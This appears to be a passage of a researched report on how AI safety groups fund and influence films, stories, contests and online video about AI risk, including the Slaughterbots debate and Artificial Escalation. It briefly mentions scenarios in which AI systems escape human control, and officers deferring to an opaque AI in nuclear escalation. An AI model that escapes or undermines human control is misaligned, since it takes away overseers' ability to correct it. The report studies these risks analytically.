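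Barthes met the writer Alexander Weinstein at the workshop, and while talking they had an idea for a futuristic AI story that they were thinking of developing together. This was the most promising result, though it had little to do with the exercise. The Exchange presumably runs its retreats in the hope of such conversations. A funder would find it hard to claim much credit, since two people who already write about the future might have met elsewhere.

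The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has paid other groups to work with storytellers. In the notice of its 2023 grant to Hollywood, Health & Society, FLI gives autonomous weapons as its example of irresponsible uses of AI and does not mention misalignment. An autonomous weapon can be terrifying while doing exactly what its owner wants, and it is much easier to film than a system with a slightly wrong goal. The grant therefore paid for education about a danger FLI takes seriously, but not about misalignment, the danger it most often accuses Hollywood of getting wrong.

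The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $250,000 for a project led by Romain Vakilitabar, which aims to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media" and to democratize discussion of AI. His collaborators include PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange. FLI published the notice in May 2026, so it is too early to expect a film or series from it. The project has a harder task than a hotline because it has to interest people who never asked for an expert, while callers to the Exchange have already decided they need one.

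Plausible Studios, a writers' collective, creates film and television stories about how AI might transform the world and offers consulting to others. It says its members have worked in machine learning research, forecasting, policy analysis and journalism, so a client could get technical knowledge and help with a scene from the same people. But its website lists no members, clients or finished productions, which makes its influence impossible to judge.

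The AI Safety Fiction Collective claims that solutions to the most pressing problems in AI safety might appear first in science fiction. It points to Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote about communication satellites before they existed. This example is weak support, because readers remember the predictions that came true and forget the rest. A story can suggest a problem worth studying, but it can't show that a safety method works on a real system.

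### Why writers might listen, or refuse

Anyone who advises screenwriters about AI is entering a labor dispute. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The strike affected more than 11,000 writers, and AI became one of its most contentious issues. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting*, the writers won the first rules on AI in any creative industry's union contract.

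In December 2025, 18 film, television and media professionals announced the Creators Coalition on AI, with more than 500 signatories. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists its priorities:

- openness, consent and payment when companies use people's work as data
- job protection and planning for workers whose jobs change
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes
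- human authorship

The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of its best-known supporters, says the threat comes from the business practices of big AI companies, not the technology itself. AI safety organizations would say it comes from both.

The two groups could still cooperate. The coalition says it is drawing a line between people who want to develop AI fast and people who want to do it right, and most AI safety organizations would gladly count themselves in the second group. A writer who is angry with AI companies may be glad to hear from a researcher who thinks those companies are reckless, though less so if the researcher tells her that the threat to her job is minor compared with extinction.

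That tension became public in September 2026, when AI researchers were warning that the technology might kill everyone. The Verge asked studios and unions for their reactions. According to the excerpt in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026), no studio answered, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East did. The Verge reported that entertainment labor groups were urging the public to stay focused on what AI is already doing.

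A different objection to requests for hopeful stories is that writing them makes it hard not to feel like a shill for technology companies. Thickstun came to the Stanford workshop wanting more positive stories about technology, and he says this objection stopped him dead when someone raised it. Screenwriters who picketed in 2023 might be even harder to persuade.

Many writers do use AI tools, however. Dara Resnik, whose credits include *Jane the Virgin* and *Daredevil*, published a confession in 2026 that she uses AI "quietly and effectively." She told the Los Angeles Times that a lot of people "eviscerated" her for it, while many others were relieved that someone had said it (*Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI*, 2026). She won't use AI on work she is hired to write. An adviser will misjudge some writers by assuming that they all hate AI or that those who use it will admit it.

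Technology companies have also sought influence in Hollywood, with far more money than any AI safety organization has put into advising writers. Google commissions short films and has invested roughly $75 million in A24, which released *Ex Machina* in the United States. The Los Angeles Times says the amount is in line with other backers' investments in A24, and such a stake need not bring any say over scripts.

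Google also took part in private talks about AI that ran for nearly three years. The Ankler's *First Look* reports that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began bringing filmmakers and technologists together in November 2023, just after the strikes. The Ankler's own people attended and promised to keep the talks off the record. The meetings later moved to the institute's campus, which seemed like neutral ground because the studios and unions both sit on its board. Mira Lane, a Google vice president who joined through Ruskin, says the aim was to let people "seize control of the narrative".

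By August 2026, the group had grown to about 120 people and published "Human Generative Workflows", a document about how filmmakers use AI, not how films should portray it. It distinguishes among ordinary software features such as noise reduction, generative tools that an artist controls closely, and footage that a machine produces from a prompt. The group deliberately left out training data, licensing, consent and lost jobs, which make up much of what the Creators Coalition is fighting about. The document's main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film that a team of about 45 made with engineers from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

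Even so, the talks gave technologists regular contact with Oscar-winning filmmakers and studio executives, who can decide what gets made, whereas an expert from the Exchange gets a couple of hours with one writer. The talks probably had some effect on which AI stories seem reasonable to make, but The Ankler reports no case in which they did.

Writers have also begun to use AI products for some of an adviser's work. Resnik brainstorms with AI at 1 a.m., when her writer friends are asleep, and uses it to invent medical scenarios that she later checks with doctors. The producer Brian Grazer roughs out stories with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, before handing them to a screenwriter. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *As Hollywood leans into AI, the real battle is over likeness* (2026) that a process that could once take up to a year now takes him about a week. Outsiders have had the most room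 to change a premise at this early stage. A writer who asks a chatbot how an AI system might go wrong gets her first answer from an AI company's product, and any human expert she calls later will be correcting an existing outline.

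## Short films made by the campaigners

An *advocacy film* is one that an organization pays for to support its own policy demand. The organization chooses which danger to show, approves the script and ends the film by telling viewers what governments should do. This gives it more control than an adviser has on someone else's film. Alex Garland, for example, could ignore his adviser and keep Ava's smile because *Ex Machina* was his film. The drawback of an advocacy film is that viewers can see that someone wants something from them.

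The best-known campaign film is *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released on November 12, 2017. They wanted a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without a human deciding on each target.

### How *Slaughterbots* came about

Russell thought that he and others who feared autonomous weapons were failing to explain why. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017), he described meeting a very senior US Defense Department official who said in earnest that his experts saw no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell was worried instead that one person could launch any number of them. He reasoned that if this official had missed the point, probably everyone else had too.

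Russell wrote a one-page outline and happened to meet people who could produce it. The production company, Space Digital, turned the outline into a script and rewrote it until, Russell said, little of his original remained. FLI agreed to pay once he and the company had roughly settled the script. Stewart Sugg directed. Labocine's listing for *Slaughterbots* (2017) credits only Matt Wood as writer, while shortfil.ms' listing also credits Russell. The word "control" therefore overstates the campaigners' role in the scenes, since they supplied the argument and the ending but left the story to professionals.

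The film lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds and opens with a product launch, which was the company's idea. The head of a firm called StratoEnergetics walks on stage like Steve Jobs and shows off a drone that fits in his palm. It dodges, recognizes a face, and fires a small explosive charge into the skull of a mannequin. The audience laughs and claps. He tells them "Nuclear is obsolete," a line quoted in Brimelow's *The short film 'Slaughterbots' depicts a dystopian future of killer drones swarming*, and says a $25 million order would kill half a city. News footage then shows drones killing US senators and student protesters, and nobody knows who sent them. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one in his hand.

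Russell then appears as himself for about forty seconds. He says the film "shows the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have." In his view, AI could do enormous good, even in defense, but letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He adds that thousands of fellow researchers agree and that time to act is running out. Because Russell vouches for the plot as a scientist, it is fair to judge it as a forecast.

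FLI and Russell showed the film in Geneva that week at an event held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, alongside UN talks on autonomous weapons. Common Dreams (2017) reported that they hoped to put pressure on the government experts at the talks, which took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already bans blinding lasers.

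On December 5, Crowder reported that the film had hundreds of thousands of hits on YouTube. By December 22, it had passed 2 million views. Kallenborn (2020) gives a figure of more than 70 million across several platforms by the end of 2018 in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*. The Future of Life Institute still gave the figure as "over 70 million" three years later in *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021), so either the audience had almost stopped growing or the institute hadn't updated the number. Platforms can also count a view after a few seconds, so these figures may include people who stopped watching long before Russell appears.

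### The argument over its premises

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had helped write the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, attacked the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the opening of the article, which his think tank, CNAS, posted on its website as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he grants that the film works as propaganda but says it fails "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

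Scharre accepted that engineers could build such a drone. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four other assumptions he disputed, which he ranked from questionable to "completely fanciful":

- Governments will mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defense against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

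Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. A blog post, *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), quotes long passages of their reply.

On mass production, Russell and his co-authors pointed to the Switchblade, an American drone with a wingspan of 0.6 meters that its makers were already producing in quantity for use against people. It needed a radio link to an operator, but the Pentagon was funding work on drones that could hunt in packs with only occasional contact. The US Air Force had also released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones from three fighter jets, and they flew as a swarm. Russell and his co-authors found it hard to see why anyone would want 103 of them merely for reconnaissance, but this is a weak guess about motive.

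The campaigners' better argument was that the buyer's motive hardly matters. Anyone who gets hold of a weapon made for killing soldiers can use it on civilians, and once drones need no pilots, one operator can launch thousands. Russell compared this to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because software repeats the same step.

Scharre replied to the claim about defenses by saying that every weapon meets a countermeasure. The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and snare small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Some of the film's drones blow holes in walls to let others through, but he said several layers of defense would deal with that. Russell and his co-authors responded by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. After 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures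 were no more than 1.5% effective, lower than nine months earlier. This shows that a desperate government can fail to defend against a weapon for most of a year, which would be long enough for a massacre, but it doesn't show that the failure would continue.

Crowder asked Russell whether he believed the film's executive, who calls his drones unstoppable. "Well, of course, he would say that," Russell answered, but he knew of no effective countermeasure himself. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher writing for Lawfare, also feared that slaughterbots were coming, but he argued instead that governments should immediately fund research into defenses that police could carry in their cars.

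The two disputes about terrorists depend largely on the first dispute. Scharre thought governments could keep military drones out of terrorists' hands, but that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons. Russell and his co-authors replied that a mass-produced drone would probably cost less than an AK-47. They estimated that Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion could have bought millions of them if a black market existed. There would be no black market unless factories were making the drones. Russell had told Crowder that a group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, and would need autonomy only if it used tens of thousands.

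Kallenborn later concluded, in a study for a US Air Force research center, that armed, fully autonomous swarms do count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could kill very large numbers of people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Russell commented on a draft. But Kallenborn expected non-state groups to have particular trouble making drones communicate and adapt to one another. His point about civilians and soldiers also fits the film poorly, because the film's drones are very good at telling people apart.

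Scharre said it was unclear whether a treaty would even cover weapons that pick their victims so precisely, and that a ban wouldn't stop anyone from building crude ones at home. Russell modeled his treaty on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He told Crowder that chemical weapons are easy to make, but that nobody mass-produces them because of the convention. One reason is that a chemical company must find out who is ordering 500 tons of an ingredient. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell proposed similar inspections to catch secret mass production of drones. This is a reasonable case for a treaty, but the treaty offers less protection than viewers might expect. It might prevent an attack by a million drones but leave the murder of a few senators about as easy as before.

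### What later wars have shown

Drones are now mass-produced. In April 2025, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) estimates that the war in Ukraine had cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of between ten and a hundred, which put it within reach of individuals. Schneier (2025), in *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack*, compares the 117 drones that Ukraine sent against Russian bombers, at perhaps $300 each, with aircraft worth about $7 billion. Governments bought these drones to fight a war rather than to massacre civilians, as Scharre would have expected. But Russia also sends cheap drones every night to overwhelm Ukraine's defenses by number, and Russell had warned about this kind of scale.

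But most of these drones still have human pilots. Choussat (2026) explains that so far only people can tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy or work around decoys and hidden defenses. He adds that a drone meant for indiscriminate killing would be easier to build. Russell made a similar point in 2017, saying that a slaughterbot that worked half the time would be good enough. He also guessed that a wartime crash program could produce the film's weapon in under two years. Nobody is known to have run such a program, so the absence of face-hunting swarms isn't evidence for or against his guess.

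Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear, but they have not made anyone safe for long. Russian units fly drones that trail an optical fiber, which nobody can jam. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) describes a Ukrainian prototype for stopping them, a long strand of spinning razor wire that cuts the fibers. But someone would have to place the wire between the drone operators and their target, and a city could not do that without knowing which direction the attack would come from.

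Armed groups have used drones on a smaller scale than the film imagined. Islamic State had used them in attacks by 2016, but the Hoover Institution notes that this took a special unit and a focused effort. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* describes an attack by 31 homemade drones that did millions of dollars of damage to a Russian base in Syria, at about the time of the IEEE Spectrum exchange. According to War on the Rocks, those drones flew to a set location by satellite navigation and did not choose their own targets. The attack is evidence against Scharre's doubt that such groups could coordinate anything large, though 31 drones are far fewer than the thousands that would make autonomy necessary.

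### A sequel and a nuclear war

FLI released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on November 30, 2021, shortly before a major conference of the weapons convention. It shows autonomous weapons spreading from armies to any group that wants to kill a particular kind of person. The first film had ended with a warning and a web address, but this one includes a specific remedy, a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended the ban, and FLI endorsed it and sent viewers to an Amnesty International petition.

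FLI also answered its critics. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, wrote that since the first film "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield." His claim depended on defining a slaughterbot as any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. That definition includes machines much larger than a palm-sized drone, and Scharre had not disputed that engineers could build those. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reported that Turkey planned to use autonomous Kargu quadcopters in Syria in early 2020, but said only that fully autonomous weapons "may be operating" in war zones.

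The Future of Life Institute released *Artificial Escalation* on July 17, 2023. It was produced by Space Film & VFX, which had also produced the sequel. The film is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both put AI into the systems that detect attacks and relay orders to nuclear forces, hoping to give commanders better information and more time. When something goes wrong, American, Chinese and Taiwanese officers find that everything happens faster, that they can't work out what is going on, and that they have almost no time to stop the war from spreading.

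The film shows people handing over control to an AI while believing they still have it. An opinion article tied to the film, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial Escalation* (2023), calls this a third way of losing control of AI, besides a rogue system and a malicious user. The film's officers take part in decisions, but they defer to the computer because it is quick, they are hearing nothing through their usual channels, and they don't understand it well enough to overrule it.

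The article gives other reasons that are harder to film. Two opposing AI systems may push each other to extremes, as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Developers also have no data from real nuclear wars to train a system on, so they must invent it without knowing everything the enemy can do.

On the film's web page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks countries to prohibit some uses of AI in nuclear command and to ensure that humans keep control, a less specific demand than a treaty. The accompanying *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) sets out options from other people's research and states that they are not FLI's own positions. FLI also published a longer backstory with notes on the real events and research behind it. That November, FLI (2023) issued its own recommendations and cited the film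 in a footnote as a dramatized account of escalation, which can illustrate the argument but adds no evidence for it.

*Artificial Escalation* does not seem to have provoked a dispute like the one over *Slaughterbots*. Much of the attention gave FLI another chance to make its case, since TIME questioned Tegmark by email and the Bulletin published the opinion article. Experts also had less to object to. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had already listed faster wars, accidental escalation and loss of human control among the risks, and a US national commission on AI had warned that automation would leave less time to calm a crisis. Scharre himself has worried about combat too fast for people to control.

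FLI returned to drones in March 2025 with the video *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*. It also pays other people to make videos. According to DigiconAsia, its Digital Media Accelerator supported one about AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development and may escape human control. *Writing Doom*, a short film about superintelligence, came out of an FLI contest.

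AI in Context, a video channel about AI risk, reviewed its early work in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos*. A reader admired the results but asked what the team was evaluating for, since a large audience "does not equal changing the path we're on." FLI's films are easier to judge by that standard because each made a policy demand and was meant to influence a meeting.

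### The claimed effect on diplomacy

The Future of Life Institute counted more than 10 million views of the sequel on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. It said that this audience and the press coverage put the film in a good position to influence UN delegates. The record of the talks offers little evidence that the film influenced them.

| Date | Film | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | *Slaughterbots* | Government experts in Geneva agree to keep talking |
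| November–December 2021 | *if human: kill()* | The weapons convention's Sixth Review Conference ends without opening treaty negotiations |
| July 2023 | *Artificial Escalation* | The UN Security Council discusses AI the next day |
| December 2023 | | The UN General Assembly votes 152 to 4 for a resolution on autonomous weapons |
| November 2024 | | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions |
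| December 2024 | | The General Assembly votes 166 to 3 for further consultations |
| November 2025 | | A General Assembly committee votes 156 to 5 for another resolution, with the United States now opposed |
| November 2026 | | The convention's Seventh Review Conference is due |

FLI chose release dates to match the meetings, so the timing of a film is not evidence that it influenced the delegates. The process was also well under way before *Slaughterbots* came out. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, and governments had scheduled the 2017 talks in 2016. In *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*, Russell, Tegmark and Walsh had already warned about cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands.

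Russell called the 2017 result "a small victory" because no country had blocked further talks. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had called for a ban. Russell didn't credit the film with either outcome, and he said Russia was the most likely country to obstruct the process. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one government can hold up a treaty even if millions of people elsewhere have watched the film.

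The General Assembly has no such rule, and its votes since 2023 show broad support for action. But they followed years of lobbying by the Red Cross and the campaign, and took place during a war in which people could watch real drones killing people. The American switch in 2025 followed a change of president. Crediting a film with any of these votes would take a delegate saying it changed her government's position, or an official paper that relies on it.

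The film's smaller effects are easier to trace. In 2015, campaigners were writing open letters about "armed quadcopters". Two years later, *Slaughterbots* gave them a word that people remembered. Andrew Yang linked to the film while running for US president and calling for a global ban. In April 2018, a Swiss government center cited it when testing a three-gram explosive charge on a model head, and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. Kallenborn opened his Air Force paper with the film and asked whether Russell was right. The film gave officials and analysts a scenario to test, much as Winsten gave Americans a phrase. Opponents could also criticize the film itself. Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban 'Killer Robots' in Warfare Is Misguided*, complained of a "shock campaign" that even included a website for the fictional arms company.

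Russell thought a ban within a decade, by December 2027, was less likely than not. He thought a weaker measure was more likely, such as an informal moratorium or a ban limited to weapons that target people.

The nuclear agreement came 16 months after *Artificial Escalation* and concerned the same danger, but the timing doesn't show that the film influenced it. FLI was also pursuing the issue in other ways, and later funded a February 2025 meeting of nuclear and AI experts, which the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarizes. The agreement is narrower than what FLI asked for, because it covers only the decision to launch. It would not have stopped the officers in the film, who formally keep that decision but make it too fast, on a computer's advice. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recommends extending the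 agreement to every nuclear-armed state.

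## Prizes and grants for cautionary stories

An organization that doesn't want to produce its own film can offer a prize or a grant. The difference between the two matters most when the work turns out badly.

Artists who enter a contest and lose are not paid for their work, whereas a funder who gives a grant loses the money if the novel is never finished. But a grant can also let a writer turn down other jobs for a few months, which the chance of a prize cannot do.

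The choice between prizes and grants also affects the content of the stories. Contest organizers have to announce in advance what they will reward, and entrants who want the money write to fit that description. Grantmakers can fund an idea that no organizer would have thought to ask for.

### What FLI's judges rewarded

FLI opened its contest Superintelligence Imagined on May 31, 2024, and gave entrants three months to submit their work. Entry was free, and almost any medium qualified. The lead organizer asked for "creative educational materials" in the launch post, *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined*. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director and one of the judges, described art as a powerful tool for education in remarks published in FAD Magazine.

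Every entry had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The judges scored each entry on how effectively it conveyed the risks, whether it was scientifically accurate and plausible, and how easily large numbers of people could enjoy it in different settings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called conveying the risks the most important criterion and warned that entries weak on it were very unlikely to succeed. FLI said it wanted bold and creative work, but artistic merit was not one of the three criteria. It valued accuracy because it thought an unrealistic story was unlikely to make people take the issue seriously.

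FLI gave entrants a reading list that included opposing arguments, among them *Don't Fear the Terminator*, and suggested that they might want to address these for a skeptical audience. But a film arguing that the skeptics were right would have had almost no chance of winning, even if it was very good.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to give five prizes of $10,000 in its contest, which had nine judges and drew more than 180 entries. It liked *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about a television writers' room, so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000 for the film and still awarded the five planned prizes. On October 25, 2024, FLI announced the six winners and a total of $70,000 in prizes. The extra money can't have attracted anyone to the contest, since FLI added it after seeing the entries.

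Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) presents the other five winners:

- six covers of imaginary magazines from the future
- a video interview with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio
- a video explainer with LEGO animation, aimed at young people
- "The Great Plan," a multimedia story by the German writer Karl von Wendt
- *Zara Mars*, a graphic novel in which a spaceship captain discusses superintelligence with her ship's AI on the way home from Mars

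The two videos are nonfiction, and the graphic novel came with a classroom discussion guide. Seven other entries received honorable mentions but no money.

Many of the judges' comments read like feedback on a lesson, and following all of them would probably make a scene worse. Sofia praised *Writing Doom* because it "covers so many issues" and explains what superintelligence is. She thought *Zara Mars* should have explained protein folding and the Turing test more fully. Beatrice loved the footnotes in *Beyond Control*, a short story that won an honorable mention, because they gave it credibility. Elise admired an animation that cast the footballer Lionel Messi as a superintelligent AI, but wanted a few more examples.

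The judges were also impatient with long works. Eddy struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated guide. Beatrice and Justin each thought a 34-minute film would have been better at about a third of the length. Preferring short works is sensible for YouTube videos, but it would rule out most feature films.

The judges also praised scripts, artwork and production quality, and FLI said it had created the grand prize partly because *Writing Doom* was "striking and entertaining." In "The Great Plan," a president announces a plan to an ecstatic crowd, while the people who have to carry it out wonder why it needs so many data centers and why nobody is allowed to ask questions. The audience never learns what the plan is. Alexis, another judge, liked that mystery but also saw in it a lesson about blindly following an AI whose goals people can't understand.

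The judges could reward a good story, but the rules gave entrants little reason to count on that. FLI published comments, often abridged, on only the 13 works it featured, so outsiders can't tell whether a better story lost because it explained too little.

### What an entry was worth

FLI's $70,000 in prize money averaged just under $389 for each of the more than 180 entries. If an average entry took 40 hours, which seems low for anything animated, that was less than $10 an hour. Only six entries won money. A seven-person team in the Philippines that built a video game received an honorable mention. Winning teams also had to share their prizes, so the six people behind the magazine covers would have received about $1,667 each from an equal split.

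This was a good bargain for FLI, which got 13 works to show on its website for about $5,400 each, not counting staff and judges' time. The makers kept their rights but gave FLI a permanent, royalty-free license to host and distribute the work. They also had to let visitors to FLI's site see featured works for free. FLI suggested that makers who wanted to charge for the full version could offer a free demo, but a filmmaker hoping to sell to a streaming service would still have reason to hesitate.

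Contests like this favor people with spare time, their own equipment or another income. They also favor short work, because few people can write a good novel in three months. The anonymous maker of the 80-minute animated guide had produced part of it before the contest began and finished it for the deadline, but it was still eligible.

One winner, the YouTuber Dr Waku, interviewed Bengio and said that Bengio would likely not have taken part without the competition. Prizewinners have reason to be generous to the sponsor, but the claim is specific and believable, so it is some evidence that the competition made a difference. The competition may have helped Dr Waku more by giving him a reason to approach a famous scientist than by paying him.

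Smaller contests have attracted writers too. *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners* reports between 33 and 40 submissions in about two months, depending on how the organizers counted. Participants in a writing retreat that September produced about 21 more stories and scripts. A retreat costs more per person, but the organizers know who is writing and can talk to them before they finish their stories.

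The Effective Altruism Forum's *Creative Writing Contest* awarded its $10,000 first prize to a writer called atb for "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing," which opens with Death visiting a witch. A story with that opening would probably not do well under FLI's rules.

### A contest about one essay

FLI's next large contest asked artists to promote Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). In it, he calls on people to "close the gates" on superintelligence and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level, before humanity loses control. The contest ran from September 3 to November 30, 2025, and Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries.

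They now scored craft, under the heading "Creative Execution," but no longer scored scientific accuracy separately. Entrants instead had to show that they understood the essay, which FLI expected to take two or three hours to read. They also had to help its ideas reach more people and motivate action. FLI's suggestions included an infographic of the essay's appendixes, a plank for a political party's platform and a 3,000-word story. No entry could take more than 20 minutes to get through, or about 3,500 words of reading.

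An artist could satisfy the 2024 rules by explaining a danger without endorsing any policy, but the main criterion in 2025 required work that supported FLI's argument for a policy. The results were therefore closer to *Slaughterbots* than to independent fiction, except that the artists, not FLI, paid the production costs and risked getting nothing back.

The contest received more than 300 entries. Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reports over $100,000 in prizes for five grand prize winners, ten runners-up and nine special prize winners. The advertised grand prizes of $10,000 each and runner-up prizes of $5,000 each add up to $100,000. If FLI also paid the advertised $2,500 for each special prize, the total was $122,500, or about $408 per entry, barely more than in 2024.

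Three of the five grand prize winners were games and one was an animated explainer. The fifth was "The Button," a short story by Vaibhav Jain about a researcher at a fictional AI company who is helping it win the race to AGI and is terrified that it will. She wants to stop the technology she is good at building, so the story can focus on her inner conflict without depicting a war with machines.

FLI also tried to help the winning entries find an audience. It asked entrants for a distribution plan and offered at least $500 to help promote winners whose plans were especially good. It gave a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone who referred another entrant. Winners had to publish their work in the 48 hours before the announcement so that the winning entries would all appear at about the same time. But $500 buys very little advertising, and most artists entering a contest like this don't have a large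 following.

Entrants could use AI if they rated their reliance on it from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10 (everything generated by AI). This rule is practical for an amateur without an animation budget, but it might put off a professional screenwriter who joined the 2023 strike.

### Paying before the manuscript exists

The Long-Term Future Fund has explained its support for fiction in unusual detail. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes a $20,000 grant to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who wanted to spend three months finding out whether she could write an original novel about existential risk and related themes. She had already written 1.2 million words of fan fiction based on Mercedes Lackey's fantasy novels, mostly while working full time.

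Dixon-Luinenburg thought a good novel would take about a year to write, so she promised only a detailed outline and several chapters. At the same monthly rate, the full year would have cost $80,000, more than the total FLI paid its winners in 2024.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant, thought fiction was good at showing how a character thinks and at giving a community shared words and goals. He thought it was worse at weighing evidence, because novels seldom contain graphs, and at conveying precise technical definitions. He worried that Dixon-Luinenburg would lose motivation once she was writing for a purpose, or that the book would be engaging but teach readers nothing about the issues. A three-month trial could test her motivation, but the second concern could be tested only after people had read the book.

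Habryka also asked why she needed a grant when she had written so much without one. He answered that funders should reward valuable work even if people would do it for free, and that a full-time writer is more likely to do the dull parts, such as restructuring and editing. The point about editing is fair, since her last project ran to 1.2 million words.

Habryka's evidence that fiction changes history was less convincing. He cited Ayn Rand's part in the rise of neoliberalism and Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a utopian novel often credited with inspiring the Royal Society. He also cited *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Harry reasons like a scientist. Habryka called it very likely the most important means of recruiting productive AI alignment researchers. But his list leaves out novels that influenced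 nobody, and he was especially likely to meet people who had joined the movement because of Yudkowsky's story.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) recommended giving Mikhail Yagudin $28,000 for copies of the same story to hand out at two international mathematics olympiads, and the recommendation drew objections. The fund never paid, because a private donor funded the plan before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, had made a decision. The money was for distributing an existing book to about 650 students, at roughly $43 each, rather than for writing a new one.

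Habryka hoped the story, which isn't mainly a warning about AI, would teach gifted teenagers to think scientifically and help them make good decisions about their lives and humanity's future. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum objected that nobody had shown this to be an especially good use of $28,000. They were right that the evidence was lacking, although the fund made similarly speculative grants to several people in the same round.

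FLI wanted entries to reach a wide audience, while Habryka's olympiad plan was for a few hundred carefully chosen students. If ten of those students became AI safety researchers, the plan would have been a great success, even with no measurable change in public opinion.

Few novelists seem to have asked for such grants. In 2019, Dixon-Luinenburg was the only applicant to the fund who proposed using fiction to explain existential risk. In a later discussion, *Apply to Effective Altruism Funds now*, a writer asked whether a small grant for editing and publicity would be appropriate, and said that wanting one felt "kind of selfish." A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied, "I am reasonably excited about fiction."

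Other novelists have had another source of income. Von Wendt, who won $10,000 for "The Great Plan," writes thrillers in German under the name Karl Olsberg. Max Harms, whose AI novel *Red Heart* came out in 2025, is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. A salary can give a novelist much of the security of a grant without the need for a committee to approve the outline.

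Funders outside AI safety have also backed stories about AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Creative Media Awards* supported *The Training Commission*, a novella about the compromises and consequences of AI, along with projects on biased hiring software and emotion recognition. Writers can research those subjects by interviewing people the software has already harmed, which a novelist writing about superintelligence can't do.

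### Why funders turned to online video

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) newer program for creators, the *Digital Media Accelerator*, has little to do with drama. Examples of what FLI might fund include YouTube explainers, a TikTok account with daily AI news, a newsletter about safety research, and a podcast. FLI prefers people who already have a following and will keep returning to the subject, and it requires them to disclose its support.

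The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in 2026 that the accelerator had funded 30 projects since its launch the year before. The accelerator's application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month for creators, about as much as FLI had promised in prizes for the whole Keep the Future Human contest.

The Frame Fellowship brought creators to the San Francisco area for eight weeks in early 2026. It advertised places for ten "storytellers" and offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production resources. Rob Miles, one of the mentors, had received $39,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019 to make videos about AI alignment.

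About a dozen people took part in the fellowship, including former climate activists and someone who had recently switched from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. They had to spend 60% of their output on AI's effects on society. The rule didn't require any particular conclusion, so a fellow could talk about automation at work and never mention extinction. Janet Oganah, who posts as JatGPT, mostly covers AI in relation to jobs. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women and that her followers might not otherwise hear from this part of the AI world.

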